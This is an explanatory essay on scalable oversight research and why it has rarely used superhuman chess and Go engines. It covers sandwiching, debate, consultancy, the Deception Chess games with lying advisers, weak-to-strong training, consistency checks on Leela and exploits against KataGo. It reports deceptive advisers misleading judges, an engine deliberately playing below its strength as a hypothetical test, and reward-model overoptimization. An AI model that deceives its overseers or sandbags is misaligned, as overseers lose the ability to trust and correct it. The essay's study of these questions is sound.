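# Why oversight research has rarely used superhuman game engines

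## Oversight experiments and what a superhuman game engine adds

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise an AI system that is better than they are at the task. The term dates from the 2010s. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used it for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision in training. By 2022, when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues published *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the emphasis had shifted to supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

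The problem arises from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs like those they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) says that when they can't, training will produce a model that merely sounds truthful. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that the main techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

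Testing a remedy is awkward because it requires both a supervisor who knows less than the system and someone who knows whether the supervisor got the answer right.

### Sandwiching

The usual way around this is sandwiching, an experimental design that Bowman and colleagues developed from a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical text than any clinician has read, including a great deal that is outdated or false, and its answers reflect both the accurate and the inaccurate material.

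The non-experts first try to get reliable medical advice out of the model by any method except asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. For instance, they might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay consistent. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. The clinicians then grade the result against what the same model produces under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts fell short, the researchers revise the method and run the cycle again.

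The design needs people who know more than the model because non-experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 80 lay people question a single AI adviser that argued for one of two answers. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy stayed at about one half. Without someone to grade the answers, the rise in confidence would have looked like success. The long-run aim is a method dependable enough to work the first time without an expert check, because no expert will be able to check a system that exceeds them all.

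Experimenters often simplify the design. Bowman and colleagues did not use live experts, relying instead on multiple-choice questions with existing answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did the same in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and also replaced the non-experts with weaker language models to save money and time. Both designs still depend on expert knowledge, because someone had to be able to answer the questions to produce the answer key.

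### Debate and consultancy

Sandwiching is a way of grading oversight methods and leaves open which method the non-experts use. Much of the experimental work compares two.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate. Two AI advisers see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. If one adviser recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge needs to assess only the point where the exchange stops. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a contest. Irving and colleagues treat this as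 an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

They also offered an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can run only quick checks can settle problems in the class NP by inspecting a single proposed answer. The same judge can settle problems in the class PSPACE by watching a debate between two perfect players. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, and it includes perfect play in a Go game of limited length.

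In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one of two answers, and a judge asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate, with the experimenter assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the only source of help is unreliable and the judge knows it. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbot use has much the same structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A chess player who looks up a computer's recommended move is in a similar position but has no one to question.

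### Real, simulated and information gaps

Every such experiment needs a judge who is weaker than the adviser, and the weakness can have quite different origins.

A gap is real when the system is better at the task than any person, without anyone being handicapped. Stockfish, a free chess program, is stronger than the world champion, even when the champion has unlimited time and a full library.

A simulated gap is one the experimenter creates by choosing weak judges or restricting them. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. These methods do not always produce a gap. One of the five participants answered 89% of the questions correctly without help, compared with 49% for the other four, and beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded that person from the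 analysis because the design assumes that participants lack something the model can supply.

An information gap is a simulated gap in which the adviser has read a text that the judge is not allowed to see. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human debaters read a science-fiction story and argued about it before a judge who saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. These quotations were limited to about 1.8% of an average story per round. General knowledge was no use because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

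A gap in access to the text closes as the debaters reveal more of it. With unlimited rounds they could reveal the whole story, so Michael and colleagues penalized the judge for each extra round. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who stops at once with 80% on the correct answer scores −0.32. If two more rounds raise that to 90%, the score improves to −0.25, so the rounds are worth requesting. A gap in skill doesn't close this way, because no amount of quoted Stockfish analysis would make a club player as strong as the engine.

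Kenton and colleagues raised a related objection to information gaps. They wrote that the judge in such a study is only "artificially" limited, whereas future systems will probably also surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They therefore added tasks in which the judge saw everything the adviser saw but was a weaker model. This creates a difference in skill, but the difference still depends on which judge the experimenters choose, and it can be small. Carro and colleagues, who used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser, measured what their judges knew beforehand. Human judges were right about 48% of the time, no better than chance on two-answer questions, while AI judges with no induced beliefs were already right about 80% of the time.

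### What an engine puts out

An engine is a program that plays a board game. Stockfish and Leela play chess, KataGo plays Go, and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both. Given a position, a chess engine returns a move, a numerical score and a line of play, which is the sequence of best moves for both sides that the score is based on.

It finds them by search. The program tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, scores the position at the end of each branch, and keeps the line in which each side does as well as it can. No computer can follow every branch, so the program discards most of them early. Stockfish's developers estimate that version 15.1, searching to a nominal depth of 50 half-moves, follows an average of about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each step.

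Stockfish's score is easy to misread because its developers fitted the current scale to games the engine played against itself. On that scale, +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances for both sides, with a draw almost certain. But a game between two amateurs who reach a position scored 0.0 may well end decisively, and even a player with a negative score can beat a weak opponent.

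Stockfish's output includes no reasons for a move, such as a badly placed knight or a coming attack on the king's side. Even the label "blunder" comes from websites and chess interfaces, which assign it based on Stockfish's scores. Anyone who wants a judge to read and question the reasons for a move has to build an explanation layer between the engine and the judge, and that layer will have errors of its own.

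Chess also has the endgame tablebase, a database worked out backwards from checkmate. For every position with seven or fewer pieces, it gives the result under perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach that result.

Sandwiching relies on human experts who are more capable than the model to do the grading, but no human plays chess better than Stockfish, so computation has to take their place. Tablebases matter because they give exact results in simple endings. In other positions, researchers can use a longer search or the results of games played on from the position. A longer search gives a very good estimate, but it could in principle share a blind spot with the shorter search it is meant to check.

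### The size of the gap in Elo points

Chess also has a measure of skill. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If one player's rating is higher by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The weaker player collects roughly one point in eleven games. For a lead of 2,000 points, 10^(−5) is 0.00001, and the expected score is about 0.99999. The weaker player can then expect a single point, one win or two draws, in about 100,000 games.

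This is hard to apply directly to people and engines, because their ratings come from separate pools and, in the figures below, from different variants of chess. The international chess federation's highest-ever rating in classical chess is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. CCRL (2025), a group that ranks engines by playing them against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4,080 in its October 2025 list for Fischer random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions. Simple subtraction would put Stockfish about 1,200 points above Carlsen's peak and about 2,000 above a strong amateur rated 2,080.

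Stockfish is clearly stronger than human players, but subtracting the ratings gives only a rough estimate of the gap. Elo ratings measure differences within a group of opponents who play one another, and their zero point is arbitrary. CCRL's ratings come from games between engines, human ratings come from games between people, and the two groups now hardly ever meet in serious play. Stockfish's developers add that the best engines draw nearly all their games with each other from balanced openings, which compresses the rating differences, and that the choice of openings and opponents shifts the result. They write that placing Stockfish on the human scale would require a person to play it for long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. The Elo formula is also less accurate for mismatches, where weaker players tend to do better than it predicts, so the figure of one point in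 100,000 games is an untested extrapolation.

Language-model experiments have cruder ways to measure the gap between debater and judge. Carro and colleagues inferred it from benchmark leaderboards and from their judges' accuracy before the debate. Kenton and colleagues computed Elo scores to measure how strong each debater was in debate, but they had no such score for the gap itself.

### The puzzle

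Chess engines could beat the best human players by the mid-2000s, and Go programs followed in the 2010s. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, used AlphaZero to explain the idea. Only someone about as strong as AlphaZero can judge a single Go move it makes. But if a second copy replies and the two play to the end of the game, even a novice can count the score and see who won. The experiment they reported instead used pictures of handwritten digits, with two programs each revealing a few pixels to a deliberately weak image classifier.

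Later studies followed that pattern. Michael and colleagues hid a story from the judge, Bowman and colleagues limited reading time, and Kenton and colleagues chose nine tasks made up of questions with known answers. Bowman and colleagues said they used sandwiching because no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Four years later, Carro and colleagues still held that every existing set-up relies on proxies for the gap in ability that matters. Both statements concern general ability. Programs have been superhuman at chess and Go for years, and anyone can run Stockfish on a laptop for free, yet oversight researchers have mostly continued to simulate the gap. They may have had good reason, since an engine gives no arguments for a judge to weigh, and a program can compute who won without a judge.

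## What has been tried with chess and Go engines

A few experiments have asked people to tell honest chess advice from dishonest advice, but in all of them people supplied the advice. Six searches in October 2026, four of the preprint server arXiv and two of the wider web, found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which a judge had to decide whether to accept a superhuman engine's advice. The searches used chess terms but no Go terms, so they could have missed such a study on Go.

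The informal work appeared mainly on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with AI safety researchers. As of December 2025, its *Chess* index listed fifteen posts. Three of them, all from October and November 2023, concern advisers who may be lying. The index is incomplete, since it omits a follow-up to one of the three.

Recent research has mostly used engines for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a benchmark for language models that uses Stockfish to determine the correct move. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) treats the output of a long engine search as an oracle. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) comes closer to oversight because it tries to build an explanation layer, which takes two candidate moves and describes what becomes true after one but not the other. It also tested eight language models on this task and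 found that their explanations often relied on surface features of the position. But it scored explanations by whether their ideas held up in new continuations, and nobody had to use an explanation to decide whether to trust a move.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) borrowed the Elo rating system from chess but did not use chess itself. It gave overseers and the systems they oversee separate Elo scores, and used these to estimate how often oversight succeeds. It checked the approach on a version of Nim, a simple game of taking objects from piles, and then applied it to debate, the party game Mafia and two games called Backdoor Code and Wargames.

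### Deception Chess

In an October 2023 Facebook post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested a chess experiment. He was interested in whether people could hand over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, to AI systems whose honesty they cannot check. Chess players would get advice from three experts, two of them liars, to see whether the players did better with the advice than alone.

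A LessWrong user called Zane turned the suggestion into a game with five participants. Player A, who is weak, plays against Player B, who is stronger. Three advisers, stronger than both, tell A what to play, but two of them want A to lose. A knows that two advisers are lying but not which two.

Zane added the condition that B be stronger than A. A would probably lose without help, so a win is some evidence that the help worked. One commenter argued for also trying a weaker opponent, since a loss would then suggest that the liars had influenced A.

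Zane did not want the advisers to use engines. They were supposed to explain their own reasoning, or lie about it, and they could do neither if Stockfish had done the reasoning. Zane also wanted long games, but not so long that two advisers who disagreed could play out the position and show A who won, because people deciding whether to follow an AI's alignment plan won't be able to test it first. In Irving and colleagues' AlphaZero example, playing out the position is the step that lets a novice judge the debate, and this limit removed it.

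Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, reported the first game on 3 November. Player A was Alex A, Zane was the honest adviser, and two other forum users, aphyer and Adam Yedidia, were the liars. Someone else had assigned the roles at random and told each adviser privately. Zane put Alex's US Chess Federation rating at very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers' at 1500 to 1600. No available opponent would reliably beat Alex and reliably lose to the advisers, so they settled on Komodo 12, a practice bot on Chess.com. The site rated it at 1600, but Zane thought 1200 to 1300 was more realistic.

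If these guesses are right, and using the middle of each range, Komodo was 400 points above Alex, with an expected score of about 0.91 per game against him. The advisers were 300 points above Komodo, with an expected score of about 0.85, and about 700 points above Alex. That is a large gap between two people, but small compared with the roughly 2,000 points between a strong amateur and Stockfish.

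The game took about two and a half of the three hours allowed. Alex posted a screenshot after each move, and the four of them discussed the position in a chat channel. The liars began by giving good advice. Aphyer planned to be honest almost throughout, win Alex's trust and betray him late in the game. Adam was more aggressive, and on move 17 he suggested a pawn advance that was White's first serious mistake.

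On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended moving the queen to the centre of the board. Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, privately agreed that this was the best move but tried to talk Alex out of it. He warned that the queen might get trapped, which he believed was false, and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex played a quieter queen move instead. When the players later checked the game with an engine, they found that Zane's move was a blunder because the queen really could have been trapped, and that Alex's move was the best one available.

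Later, Zane proposed a sacrifice that led to a winning endgame, but the others found it too suspicious to follow. Rejecting it made little difference, because Komodo had started giving away pawns, and Alex won easily. Adam then admitted to being a liar, so Alex had to decide whether Zane or aphyer was the honest one. He put 70% on aphyer.

Alex had won without working out which advisers to trust. In his comments in *Deception Chess*, he explained that he had concentrated on judging the moves and spent little effort testing the advisers. He took agreement among all three as a strong signal and avoided anything that looked risky. He found it much easier to evaluate suggested moves than to find good ones himself, which supports an assumption behind many oversight proposals. However, he doubted that his result would hold for a larger gap in ability.

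The win is weak evidence that Alex's strategy worked, because there was only one game. The account also includes no games in which he faced Komodo alone, so his unaided strength is a guess. Aphyer thought he could probably have sabotaged Alex if the bot had held out for another fifteen moves. Move 21 also shows a problem with using human advisers of middling strength, whose honesty doesn't reliably predict whether their advice is good. Zane made the same point about the analogy, saying that a hostile AI is unlikely to save anyone from a bad move by accident.

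The second game had a wider skill gap. Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, played against Komodo 10, a bot with an official rating of 1400, again probably inflated. He had one honest adviser, Conor Bekaert, and two dishonest ones, Blake Young and Henri Lemoine, all with Chess.com ratings of about 1900. On move 22, Blake urged Max to take a rook with his knight, while Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was short on time and took the rook at once. He lost his queen on the next move, and the bot checkmated him on move 34.

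Max identified the liars fairly well. He told the others afterwards that he was sure Blake was lying. He had misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar, but when Zane corrected him, he picked Henri as the other with 90% confidence. So Alex won while trusting the wrong adviser, and Max lost even though he had a good idea of who was lying. The results of the games alone would not have shown either of these things.

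Zane found the second game somewhat worrying. The advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general strategic ideas, and Conor had more trouble making his case that way. Zane also thought that the lack of time and Max's confusion over chess notation made the game a poorer model of the real problem. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people overseeing a much more capable AI will also be confused about basic things, and that a good adviser should notice and help.

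Zane had planned a version with isolated puzzles, which would have been much quicker than whole games, but later said in a comment on *Deception Chess* that the project had never got beyond two games. Another comment there suggested automating it, with language models playing all five roles and having access to chess programs of different strengths.

### Richard Willis's debate positions

The same month, Richard Willis posted an exercise closer to debate on LessWrong, *AI debate* (Willis, 2023). It presented two chess positions and invited readers to choose a move in each with help from a pair of "AIs", one truthful and one deceptive. Willis wrote everything the "AIs" said. He aimed the exercise at players rated below about 1700 on Chess.com and asked them not to consult an engine.

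The debate about the first position was already complete. AI A wanted Black to move the queen to a square where White could exchange it, and AI B wanted Black to exchange queens immediately. Each had an opening statement and a chance to answer criticism. A was truthful, but the choice was close because Black stood better after either move.

Five readers answered, and three chose B. Those three included the two with the highest stated ratings, one of them 2100 on the US Chess Federation's scale. Willis described that reader as a better player than himself and asked them to stay out of the second debate in case they solved it for everyone. This judge was stronger than the adviser, but an oversight experiment needs a judge who is weaker.

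The two who chose A had reasons that would be hard to use in further research. One distrusted B for assuming White would recapture in a particular way. The other thought A's move looked unnatural for a human, guessed that Willis had got it from a computer, and worried that this spoiled the test.

A fourth reader, who estimated their rating at about 1450 when in practice, sided with A at first but then changed their mind. A had defended its move with a long variation that the reader couldn't follow and had overlooked a simpler reply that the reader had spotted. The oversight was Willis's, since he had left out some lines to keep the text short and had missed others, but the reader took it as a sign of deception. As on move 21 in Deception Chess, an honest adviser of limited strength lost credibility through an ordinary mistake.

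Readers could ask questions about the second position. With White to move, AI C recommended a modest pawn move to protect another pawn, and AI D recommended an immediate attack with the same pawn. The AIs answered readers but did not reply to each other, so the arrangement was closer to two side-by-side consultancies, although Willis called it a debate.

The reader with the 1450 rating took this seriously, asking D about several of Black's replies and asking C to assess a position that might come up later. They then bluffed that they trusted neither AI and would choose between two moves of their own, to see how each AI would react. Willis saw through the bluff, and because he was playing both AIs, this affected both. The reader chose D's move with about 75% confidence and estimated that more time for questions would have raised this to about 85%.

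D was the deceptive adviser. C's move kept the engine's evaluation at +2, where positive numbers favour White, and D's move lowered it to −2. The two moves that the reader had invented for the bluff both scored 0, so the reader would have done better to ignore the advisers than to question them and choose D.

The reader later worked out what had gone wrong. All the traps they had set for the AIs involved one knight move by Black, but Black could defeat D's plan with a different reply, a pawn capture. D had mentioned this capture in its opening statement and claimed to refute it. The reader believed that claim and never asked C about it. Even with an engine's analysis and six moves of it played out, they could not see why Black was winning.

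The episode shows that a judge can ask sensible questions, grow more confident and still miss the one false statement that matters. A single reader's mistake can't establish how often cross-examination fails, and another reader, rated about 1400, leaned towards the truthful adviser in both positions. Willis ended up doubting the format. He thought advisers arguing over concrete variations would never settle the matter because there were too many possible continuations, and that either side could argue from general principles.

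In both Deception Chess and Willis's positions, then, amateurs advised other amateurs. Engines served as a weak opponent and checked moves afterwards. Human experts do this checking in sandwiching, and the engine did it well. But the advisers were fallible in ordinary human ways, and no one had to oversee an adviser whose good moves none of the participants could understand.

### Language models learning from chess puzzles

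A much larger experiment with chess had no human participants. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested whether a strong model could learn a task well from a weak model's flawed answers, as an analogy for people training systems more capable than themselves. Chess puzzles were one of three kinds of task, alongside a set of standard language problems and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

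In each puzzle the model has to find the best move. The supervisor was a small model with roughly the ability of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the student was GPT-4. Burns and colleagues first trained the small model on puzzles with correct solutions and had it answer new puzzles. They then trained GPT-4 on those answers, including the wrong ones. Finally, they trained another copy of GPT-4 on correct solutions to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision. They used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing.

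They summarized the outcome as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct solutions − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the test puzzles, GPT-4 trained on the supervisor's answers solves 45%, and GPT-4 trained on correct solutions solves 60%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (45 − 30)/(60 − 30), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as the model trained on correct solutions.

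Neither model was superhuman at chess, and a free engine could have solved the puzzles far more reliably than either. The experiment simulated a capability gap by pairing a small language model with a large one. Unlike a debate judge, the supervisor read no arguments and rejected no moves, and it had no further influence after producing its answers.

Burns and colleagues noted another way their experiments differed from the problem they cared about. GPT-4's human-written training text already contained many examples of human-level performance, so a little supervision might be enough to bring that ability out. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in the training text in the same form and could be harder to elicit.

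Later work has used the same puzzles with different models. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small neural network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether the model's answer was right. They then trained larger models on only the answers that the network rated most reliable. They used two weak models as supervisors, which solved 6.9% and 28.5% of the chess puzzles.

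Here, "weak" and "strong" refer to model size. Under the test conditions, every student scored 0% on the puzzles before training, so the "strong" models started out worse at the task than their supervisors. The best student score was 54.5%, after training on correct solutions. The best score with filtered answers was 48.2%, which required a chain of models, each supervising the next larger one.

This study also made limited use of Stockfish. In one family of models, students trained on the filtered answers sometimes beat those trained on the official solutions, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues looked at the moves that their filter had accepted but the official solutions counted as wrong. Stockfish often scored these moves higher than the official ones. Experimenters can evidently use an engine to check an answer key for chess, but the models being supervised in this study were still much weaker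 than Stockfish.

### Consistency checks on Leela

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) studied a superhuman engine in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and related their work to scalable oversight. To find errors in the engine's judgment of positions when no person knows the right answer, they looked for pairs of judgments that cannot both be right.

Suppose that a player in check has only one legal move. Playing it changes nothing about who should win, so an engine ought to evaluate the position the same way before and after. If the two evaluations differ widely, at least one of them is wrong, and a beginner who knows the rules can see this without having any idea which. Fluri and colleagues wrote the general rule as

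P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where the x's are positions, f is the engine's evaluation, P is a relation between the positions that people can check, and Q is the relation that must then hold between the evaluations. For a forced move, P states that the second position follows from the first by the only legal move, and Q states that the evaluations are equal or nearly so.

They tested Leela with three other rules. Its evaluation should not change when the two sides' pieces are swapped and the board is turned round. It should also not change when a position without pawns or castling rights is rotated or reflected, since only those give the board a direction. And it should stay about the same after the engine's recommended move is played. They tested each rule on 400,000 positions, except the one on rotations and reflections, for which they generated 200,000.

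Leela was consistent most of the time. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and evaluations that should have matched differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the rotated or reflected positions and 0.05% of the forced moves. The failures could be severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move was played, Leela put Black's chances at 0%.

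Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that gradually altered positions to make the inconsistency worse found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

Leela plays better than any person, so the gap in ability in this study was real, but nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation. People wrote the rules and a program applied them. Fluri and colleagues called their approach complementary to methods in which people and models work together to reach a reliable answer, because theirs looks for answers that are demonstrably wrong. An evaluation that passes the checks can still be incorrect, since an engine can misjudge a position and its mirror image in the same way.

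| Experiment | Who is overseen | Who judges | Is the gap real? | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deception Chess*, game 1 | Three amateur advisers, two of them lying | A weaker amateur | No, about 700 points between people | 1 game |
| *Deception Chess*, game 2 | Three stronger amateurs, two of them lying | A beginner | No, though wider than in game 1 | 1 game |
| Willis, written debate | Two "AIs" written by an amateur | Forum readers | No, and one judge was stronger than the writer | 5 answers |
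| Willis, open questions | Two "AIs" written by an amateur | Forum readers | No | 2 answers |
| Burns and colleagues, chess task | GPT-4 | A GPT-2-level model, which supplies training answers | No, simulated by model size | 50,000 puzzles to train the student, 5,000 to test |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess task | Language models with up to 14 billion parameters | Models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, plus a filter | No, simulated by model size | 8 pairs of models |
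| Fluri and colleagues, chess task | Leela | A program applying rules that people wrote | Yes | 200,000 to 400,000 positions per check |

### Attacking engines and looking inside them

Safety researchers have used superhuman engines more readily when they wanted to learn about the engine itself. Some look for ways to beat Go programs such as KataGo that are far stronger than any person in normal play. Fluri and colleagues describe two approaches. One is to train an opponent against the target program until it finds a strategy that works. The other is to look for positions that a person or a stronger program would evaluate as equivalent but the target evaluates differently. Both approaches have exposed simple strategies that defeat very strong programs.

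These studies matter for safety because they show that an engine can play excellently on average and still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. They are also comparatively easy to score, because a program can count the points on the final board. The researchers don't need a panel of judges or a tool that explains KataGo's moves.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network, doesn't require an engine to explain its moves in words or persuade a weaker player. Erik Jenner's *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, posted on LessWrong in June 2024, examined the network inside Leela for signs that it considers future moves. Researchers can test a claim like this by comparing the network's internal activity with the moves that follow.

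Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, applied a similar approach to a network that plays at grandmaster level. They looked for ideas that chess players use, such as control of the centre or a well-placed knight. They could detect these with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play.

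That finding matters for oversight even though the study had no judge. If stronger engines also depart from human concepts as they compute a move, an explanation layer that describes the move in familiar terms may leave out part of what makes it good. People can still learn from such an engine, and Lisa Schut and colleagues have had grandmasters study positions chosen to teach them concepts from AlphaZero. But a grandmaster studying those positions can assume that AlphaZero's move is worth understanding, whereas Alex and Max had to deal with advisers who wanted them to lose.

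## The view that games leave out the hard part of oversight

In the 2021 post that led to sandwiching, Ajeya Cotra considered AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero that learned Go by playing against itself. She wrote that it plays better moves than the best human players and probably plays some that they couldn't reliably recognize as good. She set it aside because getting this skill out of the program didn't pose the kind of problem she wanted researchers to practise on.

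### What the win signal settles

Cotra instead wanted to study health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. She thought it might be able to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text plausibly, so it tended to answer a question about a symptom with the sort of thing a random internet user might write. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had got it.

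Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective matches what the developers want, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective or a different one that happened to score well. Health advice has an unsolved outer alignment problem because no program can score the advice. Cotra called such tasks fuzzy.

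Go has no outer alignment problem, because training raises the model's win rate, which is also what the developers care about. Cotra added, in an edit to her draft, that the results of games would keep working as a training signal even if the model became much bigger.

A model trained on human ratings can learn to score well while producing bad work. Cotra's example of work in the right direction was a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. They first built a second model to predict which summaries people would prefer, then trained the summarizer to score well on those predictions. When they took this training too far, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive, because the predictions no longer matched what people preferred. They had to add a penalty for straying too far from the way people write. A Go program can't go wrong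 in this way, since a win by strange means is still a win. Even the weaknesses that attackers have exposed in KataGo show up as lost games, so they count as failures in the training signal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on Cotra's draft. Yudkowsky agreed that a source of truth nobody can corrupt solves some alignment problems, but said it leaves others, inner alignment in particular. He argued that a system trained ever harder on noughts and crosses soon plays perfectly and has nothing more to learn, while one trained ever harder on a real-world problem keeps getting smarter, which he expected to be fatal. He thought that where Go falls between these extremes depends on the training method. Cotra's post allows that inner problems might appear in a Go program at some scale, but she wanted case studies in which both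 kinds of problem arose.

Another of Yudkowsky's comments supports Cotra more directly. He wrote that a mechanical task with a clear objective and no people involved doesn't force researchers to confront anything interesting, because they already know how to train networks on such tasks. He also worried that readers would think Cotra wanted fuzziness for its own sake, and would rather have explained to them why choosing a task for its easy clarity is a bad sign.

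### An engine against Cotra's tests

Cotra offered several rules of thumb, rather than pass-or-fail tests, for choosing a project. She said a project counts for less the more obvious its training signal is.

One rule is that a task probably isn't fuzzy enough for oversight research if a model can become superhuman at it without human feedback or demonstrations. Go clearly fails this test, since AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. Cotra guessed that self-driving cars mostly fail too, because simple measurements, such as the distance to other cars and the smoothness of acceleration, would probably be enough to train a good driver.

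She also wanted researchers to start from an existing model with far more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. With less confidence, she preferred models that generate text or music to systems trained by reinforcement learning, and she gave AlphaGo Zero as an example of such a system. Generative models seemed to her closest to doing interesting real-world tasks better than some people can. A game engine does meet a related rule against making the model bigger, because researchers can use Stockfish as it is.

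The last rule is that the work should make the model useful, for instance at coding, translation or giving advice. Cotra explained to Hubinger that usefulness was only a litmus test for whether researchers had picked a hard enough alignment problem. Chess and Go engines are useful to anyone who studies those games, but an engine that plays well straight out of training passes this test even though there was no alignment problem to solve.

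Hubinger used Go to illustrate his objection to the draft. People learn a lot about AI by tackling Go with general methods, he said, but very little by using methods specific to Go. He was objecting to Cotra's example of getting good medical advice out of GPT-3, which he expected to take a great deal of engineering specific to medicine. Cotra replied that she wanted general techniques, with particular tasks as case studies.

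A chess study could claim the same defence if it tested a general method, such as debate or cross-examination. A study whose main product was software for describing pawn structures would be harder to defend. So Hubinger's point is more about how researchers work than about whether they choose a game, and it applies to medicine as much as to chess.

### Whether an engine hides any knowledge

A commenter on Cotra's post thought she had applied the phrase "narrowly superhuman" to the wrong system. GPT-3 isn't narrow, because if it has more medical knowledge than the average person, it presumably also has more knowledge of mechanics, chemistry and politics. AlphaGo, by contrast, has knowledge only of Go, and the commenter suspected that this narrowness was connected with Cotra's reason for rejecting it. It doesn't seem to have the kind of hidden knowledge she wanted to bring out.

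The commenter described two extremes for what might be inside GPT-3. The model might keep medical truth separate from people's mistakes and add the mistakes only to imitate people, in which case training could bring out the truth. Or it might hold a jumble of possible statements with nothing to mark the good ones. Researchers would then have to supply the truth from outside, and the commenter thought the project would be "basically doomed".

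Yudkowsky saw the central difficulty similarly. He wrote that GPT-3 has a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody knows where it is or how to make the model apply it. He hoped for methods that looked inside the system and was less keen on training it from outside with a better signal.

Game engines can't help researchers much in finding out whether a language model is withholding anything, or whether the information it holds is true or jumbled. An experimenter could build an engine that deliberately plays below its strength and ask others to detect it. This might be a fair test of their tools, but it would not answer either question about a language model.

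Someone else in the same discussion suggested trying Cotra's process with GPT-2 on problems that are already mostly solved, such as chess or algebra, to develop the method and look for safety problems. The language model would still be the system under supervision, and chess would only be the subject. This would answer the hidden-knowledge objection, but it would give up the superhuman adviser.

### Playing the position out

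In the discussion of Deception Chess, a commenter raised a different objection. They thought chess might be a difficult choice because, with plenty of time, the debaters "can basically just play out the game". The judge could then see who won without having to weigh their arguments.

OpenAI, where the idea of debate originated, describes an exchange that continues until it reaches a statement the human can judge correctly, meaning that the other side no longer expects to change the human's mind. A finished game of Go provides such a statement because anyone can count the final score. An argument about a medical treatment or a research plan may never reach a statement that is so easy to check. Debate's success with Go could therefore come entirely from this last step, which other subjects lack.

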